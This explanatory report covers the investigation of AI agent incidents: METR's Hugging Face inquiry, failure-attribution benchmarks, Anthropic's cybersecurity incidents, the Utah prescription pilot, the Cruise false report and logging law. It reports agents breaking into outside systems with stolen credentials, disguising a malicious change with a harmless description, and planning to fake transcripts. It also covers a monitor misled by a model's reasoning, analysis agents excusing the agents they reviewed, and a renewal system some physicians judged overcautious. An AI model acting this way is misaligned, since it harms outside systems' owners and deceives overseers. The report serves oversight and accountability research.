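The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but many passages made little sense out of context, and the analysis was often hard to follow. They did not have time to read much of the output from several of the searches.

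METR caught some serious errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects it missed others.

The analysis agents also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

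GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, so it was partly reviewing its own conduct. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed any. Using a model from another developer would have avoided the self-review, though that model could have made many of the same mistakes.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. METR could check messages against the board and compare reconstructed times with known ones, but its figures for how many agents joined the attack or wanted to tamper with their transcripts depend on a model's classifications. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

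### Finding the step that caused the failure

An auditor can have a complete and accurate record and still blame the wrong step. Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed automating it in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and released Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Each log is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. The best method they tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

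Newer models do better in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 126 of the Who&When runs. GPT-5.5 picked the right step in 45.2% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated attempts. Random guessing would score 11.9%. The rise from 14.2% is not entirely due to better models, because *CatchBench* left out 58 runs that differ in format and typical length. An investigator who accepted a leading model's first answer would still have the wrong step about half the time.

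Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, define it as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. They describe a Who&When run in which the agents recovered from the mistake labelled as decisive, then made another that they could not recover from. People who agree on a definition can apply it consistently. When three annotators independently labelled 30 runs using the AgentRx categories, their average agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

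AgentRx is also the name of a tool that looks for the cause in stages. It first converts the logs to a common format. It then generates checks from the specifications of the agent's tools, any written policy and the run itself. A check might test, for example, whether a number the agent reported matches what its tool returned. AgentRx applies these checks to every step and lists the violations with the evidence for each. A language model then uses the list to choose the step at fault and the type of failure.

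Barke and colleagues tested it on 170 failed runs of four kinds. The table compares its best results with those of the same language model without the added evidence.

| Kind of run | Median length in steps | Right step, model alone | Right step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
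| Incidents in cloud services | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The highest score comes from the shortest runs, where a random guess would be right about a third of the time. On the web and file tasks, even the setting that came closest was off by about 12 steps on average. The best setting differed across kinds of run, and choosing it after seeing the results probably makes AgentRx look slightly better than it would on new cases.

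An accident investigator would recognise AgentRx's mistakes. In one run, a database query failed because of an infrastructure fault, but most of the checks concerned whether the agent had written the query properly, and these pointed to the wrong type of failure. In another, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a document and planned its work on that basis. AgentRx identified the cause as a safety block much later in the run, which resulted from the original error.

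The infusion would be hard for AgentRx for a different reason. Every figure in the record agrees with the one before it, so a check for inconsistencies would find nothing. AgentRx would need the hospital's rule on old weights and the date the weight was measured, which is missing from the record.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a thin record and a weak method can produce the same low score. A hospital whose auditors kept missing the cause would not know from that alone whether to improve its logs or its auditors.

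### Recovering authorship when the logs are lost

Sometimes there is no log to examine, and an agent's text may end up in an email or a patient's notes without any record of which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes recovering that information with a method called implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities with which its model chooses words. Readers probably wouldn't notice, but over a long enough passage the choices form a statistical pattern. An auditor with a register of the keys can slide a window along the text, score how well each key fits, and mark the places where the best match changes.

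Nian and colleagues tested their own method on groups of four to six agents and report that it attributed individual tokens to the right agent with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, its accuracy in attributing text to agents was between 21.51% and 24.45%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for the other methods they tried. This measure differs from the token-level one, so the gap between the method's two results is not simply a fall in accuracy. Still, an accuracy below 25% is too low for an auditor to responsibly blame anyone on that basis.

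The method has to be in place before the text is written, so it cannot help with an incident involving ordinary agents. It also recovers only who wrote something, not what they did. The instruction to run a pump at 8.0 mg per hour is probably too short to carry a detectable pattern, and even a perfect attribution would not show where Agent B got the weight. Anyone with an agent's key could presumably also forge text from that agent. Nian and colleagues say such recovery is no substitute for good logging.

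### What an agent's stated reasoning is worth

The chain of thought was some of METR's most revealing evidence. Agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wrote out plans to fake a transcript. METR searched for signs that the agents had manipulated their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found none. It is not sure why, but it raises the possibility that the agents had not learned to write with a scorer in mind because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chain of thought. If so, investigators could lose this source of evidence when a developer changes how it trains its models.

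An agent can also be candid in its reasoning and still be wrong. The agent that planned around a missing document was not necessarily hiding anything. In another AgentRx example, a shopping agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, but a recount from the tool's response contradicted it. METR describes an agent whose environment had been reset and whose reasoning then mentioned messages that it had written but did not remember sending. If an investigator had asked the agent who wrote them, its answer would have been unreliable, but the messages were still on the board.

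An effect recorded by another system is better evidence because an investigator can check it without relying on the agent's account. The malicious change to the Hugging Face project came with a harmless description, but anyone who examined the change could see what it did. Similarly, Agent B's reasoning might include "I have confirmed the patient's current weight", but the patient-record system's log would contain only a request for a weight, not for its date.

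But effects alone rarely explain why an agent acted. The finding that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, not to steal answers, relies heavily on what they wrote in their reasoning and to each other. METR's account of what the agents did is therefore more reliable than its account of their motives. Outsiders also have a harder time checking the motives, because OpenAI limited how much of the reasoning METR could quote.

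### What would settle the question

Auditors could rely less on an agent's own account if the systems it acts on kept their own records. The systems in Liu and colleagues' tests of agents did this, and the researchers' software also saved the state of the environment before and after each run. Separate records also helped with the Hugging Face attack, where the agents' transcripts supported the company's report that it had cut off the intruders on 13 July.

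In the hospital, the pump would log the rates it received, and the patient-record system would log each query and its result. Neither agent would have permission to alter these logs. If Agent A's log recorded the pump starting at 6.0 mg per hour, the pump's log would contradict it. But permissions can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access. The hospital would need people or other agents to regularly try to alter the logs and see whether anyone noticed.

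Even when a record is trustworthy, investigators may not be able to find the cause in it. Blind tests could measure how often they succeed. One team would run agents in a simulated hospital and keep a complete hidden record of events. It would introduce faults, such as an outdated patient weight, into some runs and falsify entries in others. A second team would receive only the records that a real hospital would have. It would have to name the step and the component at fault, identify any false entries and say how confident it was. Some runs should contain no fault, to measure how often investigators blame a component that worked correctly.

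METR ran a very small test of this kind. It asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Ten of these fell between known times, and METR's estimates for those ten were accurate to within a few minutes. But this tested only one part of the reconstruction, and METR ran no similar test of its conclusions about who had coordinated the attack or why.

Planted faults can be easy to find for reasons unrelated to the faults themselves. Zhao and colleagues planted faults by editing real runs, and found that a simple check could detect one set perfectly from a mark left by the editing. They also tried another method, but people have not yet confirmed that the faults it produces resemble real ones. In a separate test on spotting unnecessary permissions, one group of examples always listed the necessary permission first. A rule that flagged every item after the first, regardless of content, found all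 510 unnecessary permissions with no mistakes.

The tests would also need to be fairly large, because a method that caught all 30 falsified records in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. The same limitation applies to the 48 attacks that Aegis blocked.

The most useful comparison would be between investigators given fuller and thinner records of the same runs. If those with the fuller records identified the right step far more often, that would be direct evidence for the kind of logging that Nian and colleagues want. If they did no better, the hospital would have reason to spend its next funding on better analysis, or on a check that stops the pump.

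## Who reviews the record

After the overdose, the hospital, the developer of Agent B, or an outsider could examine the record. The hospital holds most of the evidence and employs the clinician, and the developer knows how the agent works. Either could start the same afternoon, but might be liable for any faults it found. An outsider would have less at stake but might spend the first few weeks negotiating access.

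The choice of reviewer also depends on the purpose of the review. Routine review is for finding unreported errors in ordinary actions, while incident review is for explaining a known failure. A hospital's own staff could reasonably check a sample of doses every week and still be the wrong people to investigate an overdose that their checks had missed.

### What each reviewer can see and compel

Powers vary by country and by contract, so the table gives only the usual position.

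| Reviewer | What it can see | What it can compel | What may bend its judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (operator) | Its own logs, staff and patient notes, but not how the developers trained the agents | Answers from its staff; data from developers only if a contract provides for it | It chose the agents and may have to pay compensation |
| Developer | The model, its training and earlier versions, plus any logs that hospitals send back | Answers from its own staff | Sales, lawsuits and confidence in its own design |
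| Sector regulator | The reports that companies must file, and whatever else it demands | Documents, corrections and fines, within its legal remit | Political pressure, or having approved the product itself |
| Safety investigator | Equipment, logs and witnesses | Evidence, but not changes | Reliance on the companies for technical help |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the agreement allows | Usually nothing | The wish to be hired again or to keep its access |
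| Court | What the two sides find and present | Documents, testimony and payment | Each side selects evidence that helps its own case |
| Insurer | Claims, and whatever the policy entitles it to inspect | Little directly, though it can raise the premium or refuse cover | It saves money when it rejects a claim |
| Patient and family | The patient's symptoms, what staff told them and the medical notes | Little without a court or regulator | Grief, and the need for compensation |

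No reviewer in the table combines a complete view of the record with legal power and no stake in the result. The patient's side sees the least of the record but may search hardest for the rest. In Benavides, the plaintiffs' expert found the crash data that Tesla had failed to find.

An insurer has a financial reason to learn how often an agent makes mistakes, because it loses money if it sets the premium too low. IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic, an American company whose AI system renews prescriptions, has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the system. But an insurer can profit from covering an agent that makes many mistakes if the premium is high enough, so being insured does not show that an agent is safe.

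### The case for insiders

Anthropic's response to its own incidents shows how quickly insiders can work. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company searched its records for similar behaviour by its Claude models. It began reading transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. A week later, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

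Insiders also know where to look and can handle material that a company would hesitate to show outsiders, such as patients' data or details of a model's design. They can also experiment on the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes restarting models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. In one incident, an internal research model had identified its target as real and stopped. In most of the reruns it carried on attacking, so the stop may have been luck, which reviewers could not have learned from the original transcript alone.

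The same investigation shows how insiders can misjudge an incident. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic made it clearer in reruns that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

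Anthropic blames the July mistake on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The first account was also more comfortable for the company, since a network error is easier to fix than a model's disposition. A critic whose complaints the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says Anthropic had given Congress a similar explanation and later walked it back. The published evidence doesn't show whether self-interest affected the first account. Insiders corrected it within six weeks, using methods few outsiders could have applied.

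The July search had also missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR, which it had engaged to investigate. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

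### The case for outsiders

An outsider can report what a company would rather keep quiet. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* mentions a separate case in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose the case until Reuters made it public. Journalists cannot compel anyone to produce a log, but they are among the forums Bovens had in mind when he defined accountability.

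Outsiders can also compare records from several organizations. A hospital that finds one dose based on an old weight may treat it as a typing error, but a regulator that finds the same mistake at five hospitals has reason to suspect the agent. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions (according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*), a list that no single company could have compiled from its own records.

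Some reviewers are more independent than others. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator that would work inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant commercial dealings with the company they assess.

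METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment, but it still needs companies to give it access for future investigations. An auditor may lose access if it embarrasses a company, but avoiding this at all times may make its work of little use to the public.

### Routine review in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began letting Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions that licensed clinicians had written. The patient answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, other drugs and medical history. The system then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. The program covers 191 drugs, none of them injectable, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

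In the pilot, Doctronic's physicians check the system's decisions, and the company must send the state a monthly report. The state has leverage because its agreement not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct holds only if the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Drug Topics (2026) reports that a Doctronic physician's name appears on each new prescription and that the company accepts that it and its physicians are liable.

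Published accounts disagree about how much checking the physicians must do. Healthesystems says the contract requires them to review the first 250 patients' renewals before anything goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, followed by a monthly review for the rest of the year. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same two numbers. But Medical Economics (2026) and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), which credits Politico, report that physicians must review 250 decisions in each class of drug before the system can act alone in that class. Doctronic may have promised more than the contract requires. Fierce Healthcare later described a second phase in which the company would check 10% of cases, which matches neither version.

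In May, the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The system declined to renew in the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of these refusals and considered the rest overly cautious.

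The agreement rate rose from 91% to 97% with a second physician's review, but the second physician seems to have looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so the review could raise the rate but not lower it. To find wrongly accepted renewals, a second physician would also have to re-examine some of the renewals the first had accepted, preferably without knowing the first verdict.

The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new drug, the physician reading its notes might not notice. The clinician who approved the infusion may have been in the same position. A stricter test would have some patients speak to a physician who had not seen the chatbot's notes, and then compare the two decisions.

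Utah's Office of AI Policy has started its own review, which matters because the published figures come from Doctronic's physicians. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of it only after the system went live. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and they have since set up a joint working group with the board.

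### What 250 cases can reveal

Suppose that 1% of the system's renewals are wrong, that errors are independent, and that physicians recognise every error they see. The chance that 250 reviewed cases include at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

So the review would probably reveal a problem, but 8% of the time it would find nothing. The calculation can also run the other way. If all 250 cases are clean, the highest error rate *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

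(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives a *p* of about 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 later renewals could include about 120 errors.

Reviewers miss some errors. If physicians recognised only 70% of them, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 92% to 83%, and a review that found no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1.7%. A disastrous error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals has only a 2.5% chance of turning up among 250.

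It therefore matters whether the 250 cases cover the whole pilot or each drug class. If the permitted drugs fell into 20 equally popular classes, a single batch of 250 would contain about 12 cases from each, and 12 clean cases are compatible with an error rate as high as 22% in that class. Reviewing 250 cases per class could limit the plausible rate to 1.2% for every class, but physicians would have to review 5,000 cases in total, which would take 20 times as much of their time.

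If the system makes 100 errors in 10,000 prescription renewals, a random 10% sample reviewed afterwards will include about ten of them, enough to estimate the error rate and perhaps find a pattern. But the other 90 or so patients get no protection unless someone traces the pattern to them. Later review is also less risky for a 90-day supply of tablets, which a physician can tell the patient to stop taking, than for an infusion the patient has already received.

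Reviewing a sample helps only if someone has decided beforehand what result would stop the system. Without such a limit, the company can adjust the system in whichever direction suits it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals after physicians found some refusals too cautious. That could help patients who need their medicine but also increase wrong approvals, so the company would need to start a new sample after the change.

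### What Cruise told its regulator

After an injury, a regulator often has to rely on what the company tells it. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its system did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

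Video of the crash showed the dragging. A log limited to what the car had detected might have recorded only a routine attempt to pull over. Similarly, the robot's log in the story of Rose had no entry for her fall.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash on a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. They did not mention the dragging, according to the prosecutors' account, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. They tried to show the video, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that had to cover what happened after the crash but left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not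 correct the report then or in a further report ten days after the crash.

Within a day, NHTSA therefore had both the decisive evidence and a written account that contradicted it. NHTSA could demand a report, but it also needed someone to compare that report with the recording.

NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). In November, Cruise admitted providing a false record intending to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to put off the case for three years while the company ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually. They could prosecute if Cruise broke the agreement.

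Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for a thorough internal investigation, whose findings it had published, and for sharing information they could not otherwise have obtained. So insiders supplied both the misleading report and much of the later explanation. But Cruise told the government about that investigation and offered to cooperate only after learning that the government had opened its own.

### The access METR asks for

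Even a regulator that watched the whole video would often not know why an AI agent acted as it did. On 28 July 2026, METR proposed a way to investigate such cases. Companies would log incidents in which agents defy their users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth.

According to The Decoder, the proposal divides an investigation into two parts. In the first, investigators establish what happened, including which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. In the second, they look for the cause in how the developer trained and deployed the model, and assess whether the planned fix would remove it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give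 the public basic facts sooner.

Investigators would need four kinds of access:

- **The models.** Researchers could recreate the situation and change one circumstance at a time. For the infusion, they could give Agent B a weight labelled as two years old and see whether it asks for a new one.
- **Complete transcripts or environments.** A company that selects the transcripts can leave out the important ones without meaning to, as Anthropic's first search did.
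- **Staff interviews.** Engineers can explain why they configured a test in a certain way, or whether anyone had noticed the behaviour before.
- **Searches of training data.** Researchers would use a language model to classify the data and find out, for example, how often similar behaviour had occurred during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could provide the best evidence of a cause, but it would be expensive for a large model. Full access does not guarantee an answer, since Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause.

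METR had much less access than this in the Hugging Face investigation. A hospital would also struggle to offer such access because it doesn't own the models. It would have to secure the right to do so in its contracts with both developers before any patient was harmed.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's agreement to investigate the four Claude incidents came closer to its proposal. Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would have wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR's list of updates up to 5 November did not include a report on the incidents.

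A broader arrangement followed on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff could speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model design. Anthropic could not veto publication but could demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

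Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. The comparison also makes the arrangement look stronger than it is because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

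AI systems could do some of the reading for the six. But Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. An outside team relying on similar tools could be misled in the same way.

Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they carried out for METR under the older, weaker terms. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after its comments. This is somewhat reassuring, but reviewers who rely only on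 a company's report can find weak arguments in it more easily than missing facts.

METR published a deeper review on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such disagreements make outside reviews worth reading, because a company decides for itself whether its models have crossed its own thresholds.

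The public could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The assessment says Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories announced in October, so a different agreement may have applied. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence, though they know how much is missing.

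### Government reviewers

A government reviewer could have legal powers that METR lacks and would not need a company's goodwill to keep working, but it answers to politicians. The US body that tests AI models, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions.

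Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The report contains no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to spot one because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

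The centre would have trouble investigating a major incident even if it were completely independent. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now also runs the centre. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre would test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

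The companies' promises to accept outside auditors remain voluntary. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that lawmakers have proposed continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, and that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for all developers of such models. A compulsory audit would make it harder for a company to dismiss its reviewer, but an auditor chosen and paid by the company would still have a reason to please it.

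### Do outsiders find what insiders miss?

There is some evidence that outside reviewers find new problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research staff did the same at OpenAI and found more. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report and expected the company to revise the public version to match. The fourth Claude incident is a less direct example, because Anthropic's own staff found it while preparing material for outsiders.

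None of these cases had a control group. A second team of insiders with three free weeks might have found the same vulnerabilities, in which case the benefit came from a fresh look rather than from independence. To separate the two, a company could give the same records, tools and time to three teams: the staff who normally review incidents, employees from another department, and outsiders. No team would see the others' results. Judges who did not know which team had reported each problem would then decide whether it was real, since a team could look productive by raising many false alarms.

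If the outside reviewers found real problems that both inside teams had missed, that would suggest that hiring them improves the reviews and not just the company's image. If the second inside team did as well as the outsiders, the company could improve its reviews more cheaply by rotating staff. Independence could still matter after the review, because employees who find a serious problem may not be free to publish it. The experiment should therefore also track which findings reached the public and which the company acted on.

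The overlap between teams would also help to estimate what everybody missed. Suppose that insiders find 20 problems, outsiders find 15, and ten appear on both lists, so that together they have found 25. The outsiders found half of the insiders' 20 problems. If they found half of all the problems, the total would be about 30:

*N* ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

About five problems would then remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams would probably find the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones, so the true number would be higher. Ecologists who use the same method to count fish in a lake also get an estimate that is too low when some fish avoid nets.

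## Whether record-keeping and disclosure should be required by law

Even an independent reviewer cannot examine a log that a company has deleted or an incident that it has not disclosed. In the United States, AI developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to keep logs and disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken into other people's systems.

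Keeping a record and disclosing it are separate duties. After the overdose, the hospital could keep all six entries and tell nobody, or it could call a regulator that afternoon and have no log to hand over. Most objections to legal duties are about disclosure. If a rule only required companies to keep their logs, they would have to pay for storage and accept some privacy risk, but they would not have to publish anything.

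### The case for leaving it to the companies

Companies can act faster than legislatures. OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, along with METR's, 37 days after discovering that its agents were responsible. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024 but has postponed the parts on logging until December 2027 at the earliest.

A legislature that wrote a list of compulsory log fields today might also choose the wrong ones, because the technology is changing and engineers have not agreed on what a log should contain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for American government and industry, is still working out how logging and incident response need to change for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus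 definition of "incident" as of July 2025.

Disclosure can also be dangerous, because a report of a break-in describes a weakness that other attackers could use before anyone has repaired it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, accordingly stresses getting timely information to the right people. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, similarly said in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* that a company may need to contact the users of the affected software before it tells the public.

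This is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the system's owner, who cannot repair a weakness without knowing about it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

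The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking or otherwise gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets any problems fixed.
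3. An independent auditor or evaluator does the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

All of these reports go to higher levels within the company. None of the four layers involves telling outsiders when an agent has entered their systems. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both comply while testing quite different things. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards.

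### The October practices

Two and a half weeks later, on 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating AI agents. The practices are also voluntary but much more detailed. The following account relies on a lawyers' summary, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident.

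The practices on evidence come close to what Nian and colleagues want. Developers should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that would let an investigator reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and written reasoning. After an incident, they should preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its test environment and any actions a control rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. METR's investigators lacked much of this at OpenAI.

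Under the practices, developers should also notify anyone whose system an agent compromised, give the victims' investigators timelines and transcripts, meet their legal duties, and then volunteer further details of incidents and near misses to the government.

The infusion would probably not qualify as a control incident, because Agent B did what it was told, using old data, and did not evade oversight. The definition fits agents that exceed their tasks, but many dangerous errors in hospitals or power stations will come from agents that stay within them.

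An executive at Mitiga, a security company, raised a different objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts about 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, and says that about half reached an outside party. The practices mainly address organisations that are training or testing agents, and none of those outside parties was doing so at the time. He also wants businesses to keep their own access logs, since an intruding agent cannot write to them. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice agrees with METR's experience.

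### Existing duties to keep records

The EU AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, which apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in critical infrastructure, employment and medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, the developer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the operator. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale.

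These articles give little detail on what each entry should contain. Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A developer could therefore probably comply with a log like the infusion record, even though that record has no date for the patient's weight.

Six months is also short. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident, from January 2026, until August, so a developer that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence. In Benavides, the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data four years after the crash.

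The EU has postponed these rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring or running a power grid. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

California's SB 53, which covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power, has a much narrower rule on records. If a developer removes sensitive material from the safety documents it has to publish, it must keep the full versions for five years. The law does not require developers to log what their agents do.

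### Existing duties to report

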